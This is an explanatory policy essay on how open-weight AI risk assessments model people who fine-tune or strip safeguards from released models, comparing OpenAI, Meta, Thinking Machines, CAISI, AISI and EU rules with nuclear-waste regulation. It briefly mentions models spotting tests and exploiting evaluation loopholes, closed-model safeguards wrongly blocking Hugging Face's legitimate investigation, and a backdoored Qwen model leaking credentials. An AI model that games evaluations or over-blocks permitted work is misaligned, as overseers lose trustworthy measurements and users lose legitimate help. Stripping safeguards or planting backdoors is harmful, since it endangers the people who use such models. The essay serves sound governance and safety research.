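Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion of these trained parameters. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the full version needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has, but a compressed version runs on 600 gigabytes. Thinking Machines also sells a service that lets customers retrain the model.

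When a developer keeps a model's weights private, users have to send their requests through an interface the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. People can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on machines that nobody monitors. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

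A modifier is a person or organisation that changes a released model. Many modifiers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Others compress it to run on cheaper hardware or merge it with another model. Most modifiers have ordinary reasons. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the European rules, describes the typical modifier as adapting a model to a particular industry or function. Modification can also make AI safer. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites a team that won an American government contest with a model it had fine-tuned to find and fix software flaws.

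### How many modified versions exist?

Nobody can survey future drillers, but many people who modify AI models today publish their work on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public entries there on 28 February 2026, including both original and modified models.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and built family trees by linking each fine-tuned model to its parent. Down these trees, licences tended to become less restrictive and documentation shorter. Someone who downloads a distant descendant may therefore learn less about it than the original developer disclosed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads went to models that people had modified in at least two successive rounds.

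Counts of models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, vary. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face and Alibaba may be counting different things. According to Hugging Face's report, modifiers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in total, which is about a quarter of the 151,448 it lists.

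A small share of modified models are meant to answer requests the original would refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models, or under 2 percent. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 entries connected with removing safeguards, about two-thirds of them compressed copies.

These counts show that such modifiers exist, whereas no one can show that anyone will drill at Yucca Mountain in the future. The counts don't show what people do with the models they download. A safety researcher and a criminal could download the same file, and modifiers who keep their versions private aren't counted.

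### The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by checking how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that this overlooks what a determined attacker could do by retraining the model. They therefore retrained the larger model themselves, as an attacker might.

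They specified the attacker in some detail:

- **Skill.** The attacker has technical expertise, knows machine learning well and can collect specialized training data.
- **Budget.** The attacker can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing.
- **Limits.** The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants the model to be as capable as possible in biology or in cyberattacks.
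- **Technique.** The attacker relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.

The third assumption keeps the test relevant, because someone who could build an equally good model would gain little from OpenAI's release. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that respect. They also trained a version that no longer refused harmful requests.

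They then made two comparisons. The first was with o3, a model that OpenAI had kept private and judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, whose weights anyone could already download, to show how much danger gpt-oss would add.

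On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

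The two comparisons can err in opposite directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably exaggerated the danger that gpt-oss would add. But they acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple. A better-equipped attacker might make gpt-oss more capable than they did, so the comparison with o3 could make gpt-oss look safer than it is.

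Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out another weakness of the comparison with existing open models. A series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release made much difference. Suppose each developer accepts a gain of 3 points over the best open model available. Ten such releases would each pass the comparison but together raise the best open model's score by 30 points. The researchers therefore wanted developers to consider absolute danger as well.

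Like the borehole test at Yucca Mountain, the study considers only consequences, so the researchers did not estimate how many people would attack or how likely they were to succeed in causing harm. But in the conference version, Wallace et al. (2026) wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The amount of harm depends partly on how many people misuse the model, which the study did not measure.

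### Who chose the attacker?

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI set itself the task of testing a "reasonable range" of feasible malicious modifications, and its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. OpenAI thus chose its own scenario, which the Academy had advised EPA not to let DOE do. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, complains that decisions to release weights rest solely on developers' judgment, with no shared standards.

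OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its method. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. One of the most urgent was to clarify how much computing, expertise and data OpenAI assumed "low-resource actors" would have. OpenAI answered by pointing to its paper's description of the attacker, which calls a seven-figure budget high. The two labels, low-resource and high-budget, suggest that there is little agreement on what an ordinary attacker can afford.

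OpenAI set limits on METR's review. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, signed a non-disclosure agreement, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that OpenAI fixed its standard before it saw the results, and fixing the standard first is one of the tests for telling a convention from a hidden guess.

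METR also mentioned a modifier missing from OpenAI's description, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own version. Such a company might accidentally make the model more dangerous while trying to make it better at biology, which is the closest counterpart to inadvertent human intrusion. Wallace and colleagues recognized that harmless training could produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but their attacker has a limited budget, and METR was not asked to consider anyone with a larger one.

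### Assessments from 2026

Developers and public institutes that assessed open-weight models in 2026 made very different assumptions about modifiers.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) covers a model that writes and analyses computer code. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. It compared the model as released with three existing open models, including gpt-oss-120b. The model solved 25 percent of 40 professional hacking challenges, while the others solved 17.5 to 27.5 percent. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

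Meta's assumption may be accurate for most malicious users, but it does not justify leaving fine-tuning out of the test. A user with no expertise can download a version that an expert has already modified, and many such versions appear to exist, based on the counts from Hugging Face. Leaving out fine-tuning would be justified only if experts didn't share their modified versions, or if their changes made no difference. Meta called fine-tuning a valuable direction and said it intended to explore it in future assessments.

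Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then measured the modified versions' capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their capabilities remained comparable to those of existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, covering misuse, vulnerable users, dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

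Thinking Machines published less than OpenAI did about the person it assumed would modify its model, and gave no budget or level of skill. Its description of the fine-tuning emphasizes making the model comply with requests, whereas OpenAI also spent heavily on improving the model's dangerous skills. Readers therefore can't tell whether Thinking Machines tested the most that a well-funded attacker could do. The company did recognize the limits of comparing a model only with its rivals. It called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make those capabilities easier to use.

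Public institutes have mostly tested open models in the form their developers released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators tried to obtain harmful help only by prompting the model. They did not test a version with its built-in safeguards removed, and they described their safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

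AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattack tasks. They performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

Both institutes stated clearly what they left out. Their results describe what a user can do with the original model, and neither institute presents them as a worst case for what someone could achieve by modifying it.

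### When does a modifier become a provider?

The European Union has a rule about modifiers, but for a different purpose. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the rule determines whether another company that changes the model becomes a provider too.

The European Commission answered in guidelines published in July 2025. As WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, a modifier may become a provider if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission gives an indicative criterion for this, which is that the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original:

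modification compute ÷ original training compute > 1/3

Analysts measure this compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's individual arithmetic steps. Freshfields explains that a modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The threshold applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), that provider can train its model further without legally creating a new one.

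A modifier that crosses the threshold usually takes on limited duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it must document its own changes, summarize the data it added and have a copyright policy for them. But if the modified model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models, including notifying the Commission.

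The rule works best for a business that keeps records and intends to obey the law. It requires no estimate of how likely anyone is to misuse a model, but it assumes that the amount of computing used for a modification is a reasonable guide to how much the modification matters. That makes sense for broad improvements in capability, which generally take a lot of training, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to changes in safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations notes that making released models behave in unintended ways takes little expertise or money.

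OpenAI's imagined attacker shows how far apart the two approaches are. Suppose that processors rent for $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, both round figures for illustration. A budget of $1 million would then buy:

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about a fifth of the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. At these prices, the attacker would have to spend about $4.6 million to cross it. A modifier could therefore do the kind of retraining that OpenAI feared and stay below the Commission's threshold.

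The compute threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission can still find a significant change below it. But the Commission has encouraged modifiers to rely on the threshold. Its *General FAQ* says they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than one-third of the original compute.

The threshold changed during the rulemaking. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft on which the Commission consulted set it at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the final guidelines set it at 10²⁴, more than 300 times the draft figure. Modifiers' behaviour could not have changed that much in a few months. The Commission was choosing how many companies to burden with these duties, and its FAQ describes the AI Act as balancing innovation and regulation.

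A ratio can also miss changes that accumulate. If three companies modify a model in turn and each uses 30 percent of the original compute, together they add 90 percent, but none crosses the threshold. Models that have been modified repeatedly already account for a noticeable share of downloads, though probably few of those modifications used anywhere near 30 percent.

### The assumptions compared

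| Source | Assumed modifier | Resources | Techniques considered | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, for gpt-oss | A malicious expert | A seven-figure computing budget | Mainly reinforcement learning | Not stated; compared with models available in 2025 |
| Meta, for Code World Model | A malicious user who is not an expert in model development | Not stated | No retraining | Not stated; compared with three existing open models |
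| Thinking Machines, for Inkling | Someone who removes the model's safety training | Not stated | Fine-tuning | Not stated; compared with existing open models |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | None; a user of the original model | Not applicable | Prompting only | Not stated |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; a user of the original model | Fixed limits on computing per test | No special optimization | Measures a lag of 4 to 7 months behind closed models |
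| European Commission, for the AI Act | A company that can measure or estimate the compute | More than a third of the original compute | Any further training | No end date |

None of the six documents uses a probability that someone will modify or misuse a model. They also don't specify how long their conclusions should hold, although published weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy. EPA explicitly assumed in its WIPP criteria that drillers would keep using present-day techniques. The AI developers tested with present-day techniques and budgets but didn't say whether they expected these to remain a fair test.

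The comparison models go out of date quickly. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Weeks earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model. Computing may also become cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the attacker OpenAI assumes could buy four times as much after four years with the same budget. But by then an attacker would probably prefer a newer model, so the danger from any one old release may shrink even as modifying it becomes easier.

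## Whether a stipulated modifier would be an honest convention

Regulators could treat people who modify AI models as NRC treats drillers at Yucca Mountain. They would specify one modifier and measure the result, without estimating how many people will misuse the model. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict scientifically what modifiers will do.
2. Evaluators can measure the effects of a specified modification.
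3. A public authority can specify that modification.

The premises show that an authority could run a test with a stylized modifier, but they don't establish the conclusion that the test would be honest. That also depends on what officials claim afterwards. They can say "this model stayed below our limit after the modification we specified" without any opinion about future modifiers, but they need one to say "this model is safe to release".

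Searches found no published work comparing AI safety cases with nuclear waste disposal. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including the atomic bomb, arms control and the regulation of nuclear power. Waste disposal is not among the topics covered, though Hatz's search terms did not target it. She argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because we can learn from finding out why it fails.

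*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is stricter about borrowing from other industries. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing out that industries such as nuclear power use them, which the paper accepts only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods. By the same reasoning, resembling the borehole rule does not in itself justify a modifier rule, and each clause has to make sense for AI models.

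### What can anyone predict about modifiers?

Unlike the drillers of the next 10,000 years, modifiers are already at work, and many publish the results. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, from CBS News, reports that in late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. It is therefore safe to predict that someone will strip the safeguards from the next popular open-weight model, whereas no expert could predict with as much confidence that someone will drill at Yucca Mountain.

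Harm is much harder to predict. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with requests that a terrorist might make. Every model with its safeguards removed failed. One of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 in a version without safeguards. But apart from one extremist chatbot, the non-profit found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. That may mean few of them are, or that people who run a model on their own machines leave little trace.

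Studying typical modifiers would not settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is about highly motivated malicious actors. Such people are rare and have reason to hide. They could also read a published test and choose a technique it leaves out, whereas a prospector looking for water has no interest in defeating NRC's borehole scenario.

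The first premise is therefore true of rare, serious harm but false of everyday modification. A regulator does not need to stipulate that people will remove safeguards, because it can see them doing so.

A regulator of released models also can't exclude deliberate acts, as waste disposal regulators usually do, because malicious modifiers intend to harm strangers rather than take responsibility for the hazard. A rule would have to cover accidents too, because training a model further on ordinary, harmless data can erode its safeguards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

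### Evaluators can measure capability but not harm

OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed that a developer can modify its own model as an attacker might, then measure what the modified model can do. Few developers have done anything similar. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

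The result of a test also depends heavily on the attack. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that safeguards which withstand some kinds of tampering fail against others. Developers often report that their defences survive training on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive only a few hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare.

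Tse and colleagues recommend simulating such attacks because this gives "tighter upper bounds" on what a modifier could extract from a model. It gives a better estimate than testing the model as released, but not a true upper bound, because a better team might succeed where one team failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

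A larger gap lies between capability and harm. At Yucca Mountain, DOE can convert contamination in the water into a dose and then into a risk of cancer, but nobody knows how to convert a model's test score into a number of victims. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its scores measure whether a model supplies the requested answer, not whether anyone could use the answer. The second premise is true if "effects" means capabilities, so a modifier rule would have to set its limit on the modified model's capabilities.

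### Who would choose the modifier?

The European Commission's computing threshold shows that a public authority can fix an assumption about modifiers by rule. Public bodies also have some of the expertise they would need. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has explained that auditors need full access to an open-weight model because testing only its answers cannot reveal the risks of modification.

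For now, developers make these choices. Tse and colleagues have started to describe the possible modifiers, in four tiers:

- ordinary users, who do not change the weights but use published tricks and tools;
- skilled developers, who fine-tune models on a single machine with public software;
- professional teams, which can retrain a whole model and build systems around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise rival the developer's own.

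These tiers are a useful starting point for a rule, but one of the two organizations that wrote them, Z.AI, develops the GLM open-weight models. If a regulator adopted the tiers unchanged, an applicant would have helped write the test it has to pass.

Companies that keep their weights private have an interest too. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of these companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that commercial considerations are also a major factor because cheaper rivals threaten their business. An authority would have to consult both groups without letting either write the rule.

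The authority could settle its assumptions before the next model exists, because developers keep producing new ones. In this respect its task would be easier than that of EPA, which wrote its standard for a single site that DOE was already studying.

In another respect its task would be harder, because Yucca Mountain is entirely under American jurisdiction, while people can download a model from anywhere. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Chinese laboratories are now the world's default source of open-weight models. Even if an American test controlled what American companies publish, Americans could still use foreign models that had not been put through it.

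### Why a stipulated rate would hide a guess

EPA might seem to offer another precedent at WIPP, where it prescribes a drilling rate. Suppose that a regulator did the same for modifiers and assumed that 10,000 people modify a model independently, each with the same probability *p* of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one of them causes it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000

| Assumed chance per modifier | Chance of at least one serious harm |
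|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

A regulator could use the first row to justify banning the model and the last row to justify publishing it. All three values of *p* are very small, and nobody has evidence to choose between them.

Counting modifiers more carefully would not help much, because the choice of *p* matters far more. With 29,000 modifiers instead of 10,000, the top figure rises from 63 to 94 percent and the bottom one from 1 to 3 percent.

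A good safety record wouldn't settle it either. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the first 10,000 modifiers would still have a 37 percent chance of causing no serious harm. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean record among 10,000 people rules out only values of *p* above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the next 10,000 would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one serious harm.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that ordinary users need no skill. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a team does this. If one does, each of the 10,000 people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing serious harm, and otherwise they have none. The average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one serious harm falls from 63 to 43 percent, while the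 chance of two or more rises from 26 to 30 percent. A regulator would have to guess how modifiers depend on one another as well as how dangerous each one is.

Anyone who doubts the drilling rate used at WIPP can count the wells, but there would be no similar record for checking a rate of harm from modifiers. If an official announced that a release carried "a 1 percent chance of serious harm", that figure would mostly reflect the official's choice of *p*. Calling *p* a convention would not help if the decision to allow the release relied on the 1 percent being roughly true.

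### What changes with one competent modifier

The alternative is to assume that one competent person succeeds in modifying the model. As with the Academy's borehole, the regulator sets the probability to 1 and limits the consequences. It no longer has to estimate how many modifiers there will be or what share will be malicious.

Assuming one modifier of a released AI model is easier to defend than assuming one borehole at Yucca Mountain. Ten boreholes can release ten times as much waste as one, but after one team has published a model with its safeguards removed, a second team with the same skills adds little to what the public can do with it.

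The number of people who use the modified model still matters. Suppose it raises each malicious user's chance of carrying out a serious attack by 1 in a million, far too little for any evaluator to detect. The model then adds about a 1 percent chance of at least one attack if 10,000 people try, and about 63 percent if a million try. An authority that treats a small increase in capability as negligible is therefore assuming that few people will try to exploit it, and it should publish that assumption along with the limit.

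### An illustrative modifier rule

No authority has proposed the rule below. It is this reference's own illustration, modelled on the borehole clauses for Yucca Mountain. It would apply to developers that plan to publish the weights of a model close to the most capable of its time. An evaluator that the developer does not choose would modify the model and test it under these assumptions:

| Clause | What the evaluator must assume | Counterpart at Yucca Mountain | Does the counterpart carry over? |
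|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | One competent team modifies the model and publishes its version | One intrusion | Yes, with publication added |
| (b) | The team has the complete weights and tries to remove every safeguard | The drill hits a waste package | Yes |
| (c) | The team uses the strongest techniques published by the test date and spends up to $1 million on computing | Drillers use techniques now common in the region | No; the replacement needs an expiry date |
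| (d) | Nobody recalls, repairs or monitors any copy | Nobody seals the hole carefully | Yes |
| (e) | Users connect the model to web search and other tools | No solid waste falls down the hole | No |
| (f) | Harm to anyone outside the team counts, including people who download its version | Only waste carried by groundwater counts, which leaves out the drillers' dose | Partly |
| (g) | Outside defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stay as they are on the test date | Unlikely natural events cause no releases | No; the replacement needs an expiry date |
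| (h) | The team starts work on the day of release | Drilling happens once a package is too degraded for drillers to notice | No |

Two groups of novices would attempt safe stand-ins for harmful tasks, one using the team's version of the model and the other using only the tools available on a fixed baseline date. The model would pass if the first group did not outperform the second by more than a margin the authority announced in advance.

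Clauses (b) and (d) are less speculative than their Yucca Mountain counterparts. A real driller there could easily miss every waste package, but people routinely remove models' safeguards, and a developer cannot recall released copies.

Clause (e) reverses its counterpart because copying the counterpart would leave out an important route to harm. A developer can keep information about biological weapons out of a model's training data. But Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when researchers supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer.

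Clause (f) excludes only the team that chose to modify the model. People who download the team's version still count because they can be victims. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models using a public dataset and a rented processor. When triggered, the altered model disclosed the user's project credentials. The pass mark above would miss this kind of harm, which would need its own test.

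Like the reference biosphere, clause (g) fixes the surroundings in which the danger arises. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable may depend on how well society can withstand misuse at the time of release.

The hardest choice is the baseline date. If the authority always compared a new model with the latest open models, a series of small increases could add up to a large one. But if it never moved the date, it would eventually block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk of such models minimal. The illustration fixes the date and would let the authority move it only through public rulemaking, so that everyone could see the change.

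### How long would a result last?

Assuming that drillers keep today's techniques could overstate or understate the danger. With a published model, the same assumption can only understate it. The weights stay the same and old techniques remain available, so new techniques can only increase what a modifier can get out of the model. A test that uses only today's techniques will therefore soon underestimate what modifiers can do. Casper and colleagues report that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, has already raised some models well above their advertised capabilities.

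The authority could therefore let each result expire after, say, 12 months. Expiry would stop the developer from citing an outdated result, although it would not bring back the weights. A new test could also warn people who defend computer networks or screen DNA orders. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after a material change in, for example, training data, model design, tools or the form of release. The developer makes most of these changes, so a modifier rule would also have to require a new test when anyone else publishes a much better technique.

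Another option is to test with a larger budget at the start. Suppose that better hardware and techniques double what an attacker gets for the same money every *d* years. To represent what a budget *B* will buy after *t* years, the evaluator must spend:

*B* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

For a $1 million attacker three years from now, that means spending $8 million if the doubling takes one year, but only $2 million if it takes three. The authority has to forecast technical progress to choose between these figures. Others could challenge that forecast if the authority published it.

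Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During such a delay, an evaluator could repeat the test while the developer can still cancel the release.

### The five tests applied to the modifier

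The illustrative rule would easily meet the requirement to say openly that the modifier is not a prediction. It would also meet a requirement that current practice does not, that someone other than the applicant choose the assumptions in public and in advance.

News about behaviour affects the rule's clauses differently. If ten times as many people began modifying models, the authority would have no reason to change clause (a), because one competent team would still be enough. Clauses (c) and (g) refer to conditions on the test date, so each new test would use up-to-date assumptions without a change to the rule. A breakthrough in retraining would make earlier results obsolete but would not show that the rule had relied on a false prediction.

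On the day of the test, the result could either overstate or understate the danger. A $1 million team is far better equipped than most modifiers, but a government could spend much more. As techniques improve, the result increasingly understates the danger.

The rule's main weakness is that another reasonable assumption might lead to a different decision. DOE's borehole dose was about 9,000 times below its limit, so changing the number of holes hardly mattered. But in OpenAI's study, the retrained model differed from DeepSeek's by only 3 to 5 points on one set of biology tests. With margins that small, another training method or a larger budget could turn a pass into a failure. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test with several attacks and perhaps ten times the budget. If the verdict changes, the evaluator should report the result as inconclusive, and the rule would have to specify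 what then happens to the release.

### Would the test block useful releases?

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against precautionary limits. It says a regulator should consider how likely a harm is and how confident anyone can be in that estimate, as well as how bad the harm would be. A consequence-only test leaves out likelihood by design, so it could block a valuable model because of an attack that nobody would ever attempt. The burden would also fall mainly on open developers, since companies that keep their weights private can monitor users and suspend accounts.

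Open-weight models can help defenders, but the illustrative rule measures only harm, so this benefit would not affect its result. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, although they acknowledged "real and distinct risks".

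Others would object that the test measures the wrong thing. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper, described by Help Net Security, that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not on openness alone. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the costs and benefits of open models that could help people make weapons, but its author worries most about far more powerful AI systems that could do all human intellectual work. Someone with that priority could reasonably care more about how a release affects those later systems than about whether it passes a weapons test.

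These are good reasons to separate the test from the decision. The borehole result is only one of several findings NRC would consider before licensing Yucca Mountain, and an authority could likewise weigh a modifier test against a model's benefits. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. It mainly opposes letting low-confidence evidence decide the matter. The Manhattan Institute wants to use independent risk evaluations to encourage openness. It proposes giving American laboratories some antitrust protection if they publish capable models on a predictable schedule once those models pass the evaluations.

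### Would it license unsafe ones?

The opposite worry is that a developer would treat a pass as proof of safety. Feakins and colleagues describe what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever the developer has built. They criticize AI safety cases for arguing that a system is safe because tests at deployment found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can point to careful decisions throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards. A developer whose model only has to survive one specified attack has little reason to look for dangers the test omits.

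Developers could also train their models for the test. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers have an incentive to pass tests with superficial safeguards. Publishing a test that specifies the exact attack to resist wouldn't remove that incentive. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model might appear less capable than it is. DOE can also design its packages for the borehole test, but the rock behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

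To make such training harder, the authority could publish the attacker's budget and goals but keep the exact training data and tasks secret until after the test. Developers would then have to prepare for a broad range of attacks. The most promising preparation may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. A developer can use the stylized modifier to compare the two methods without knowing whether anyone will attack the model.
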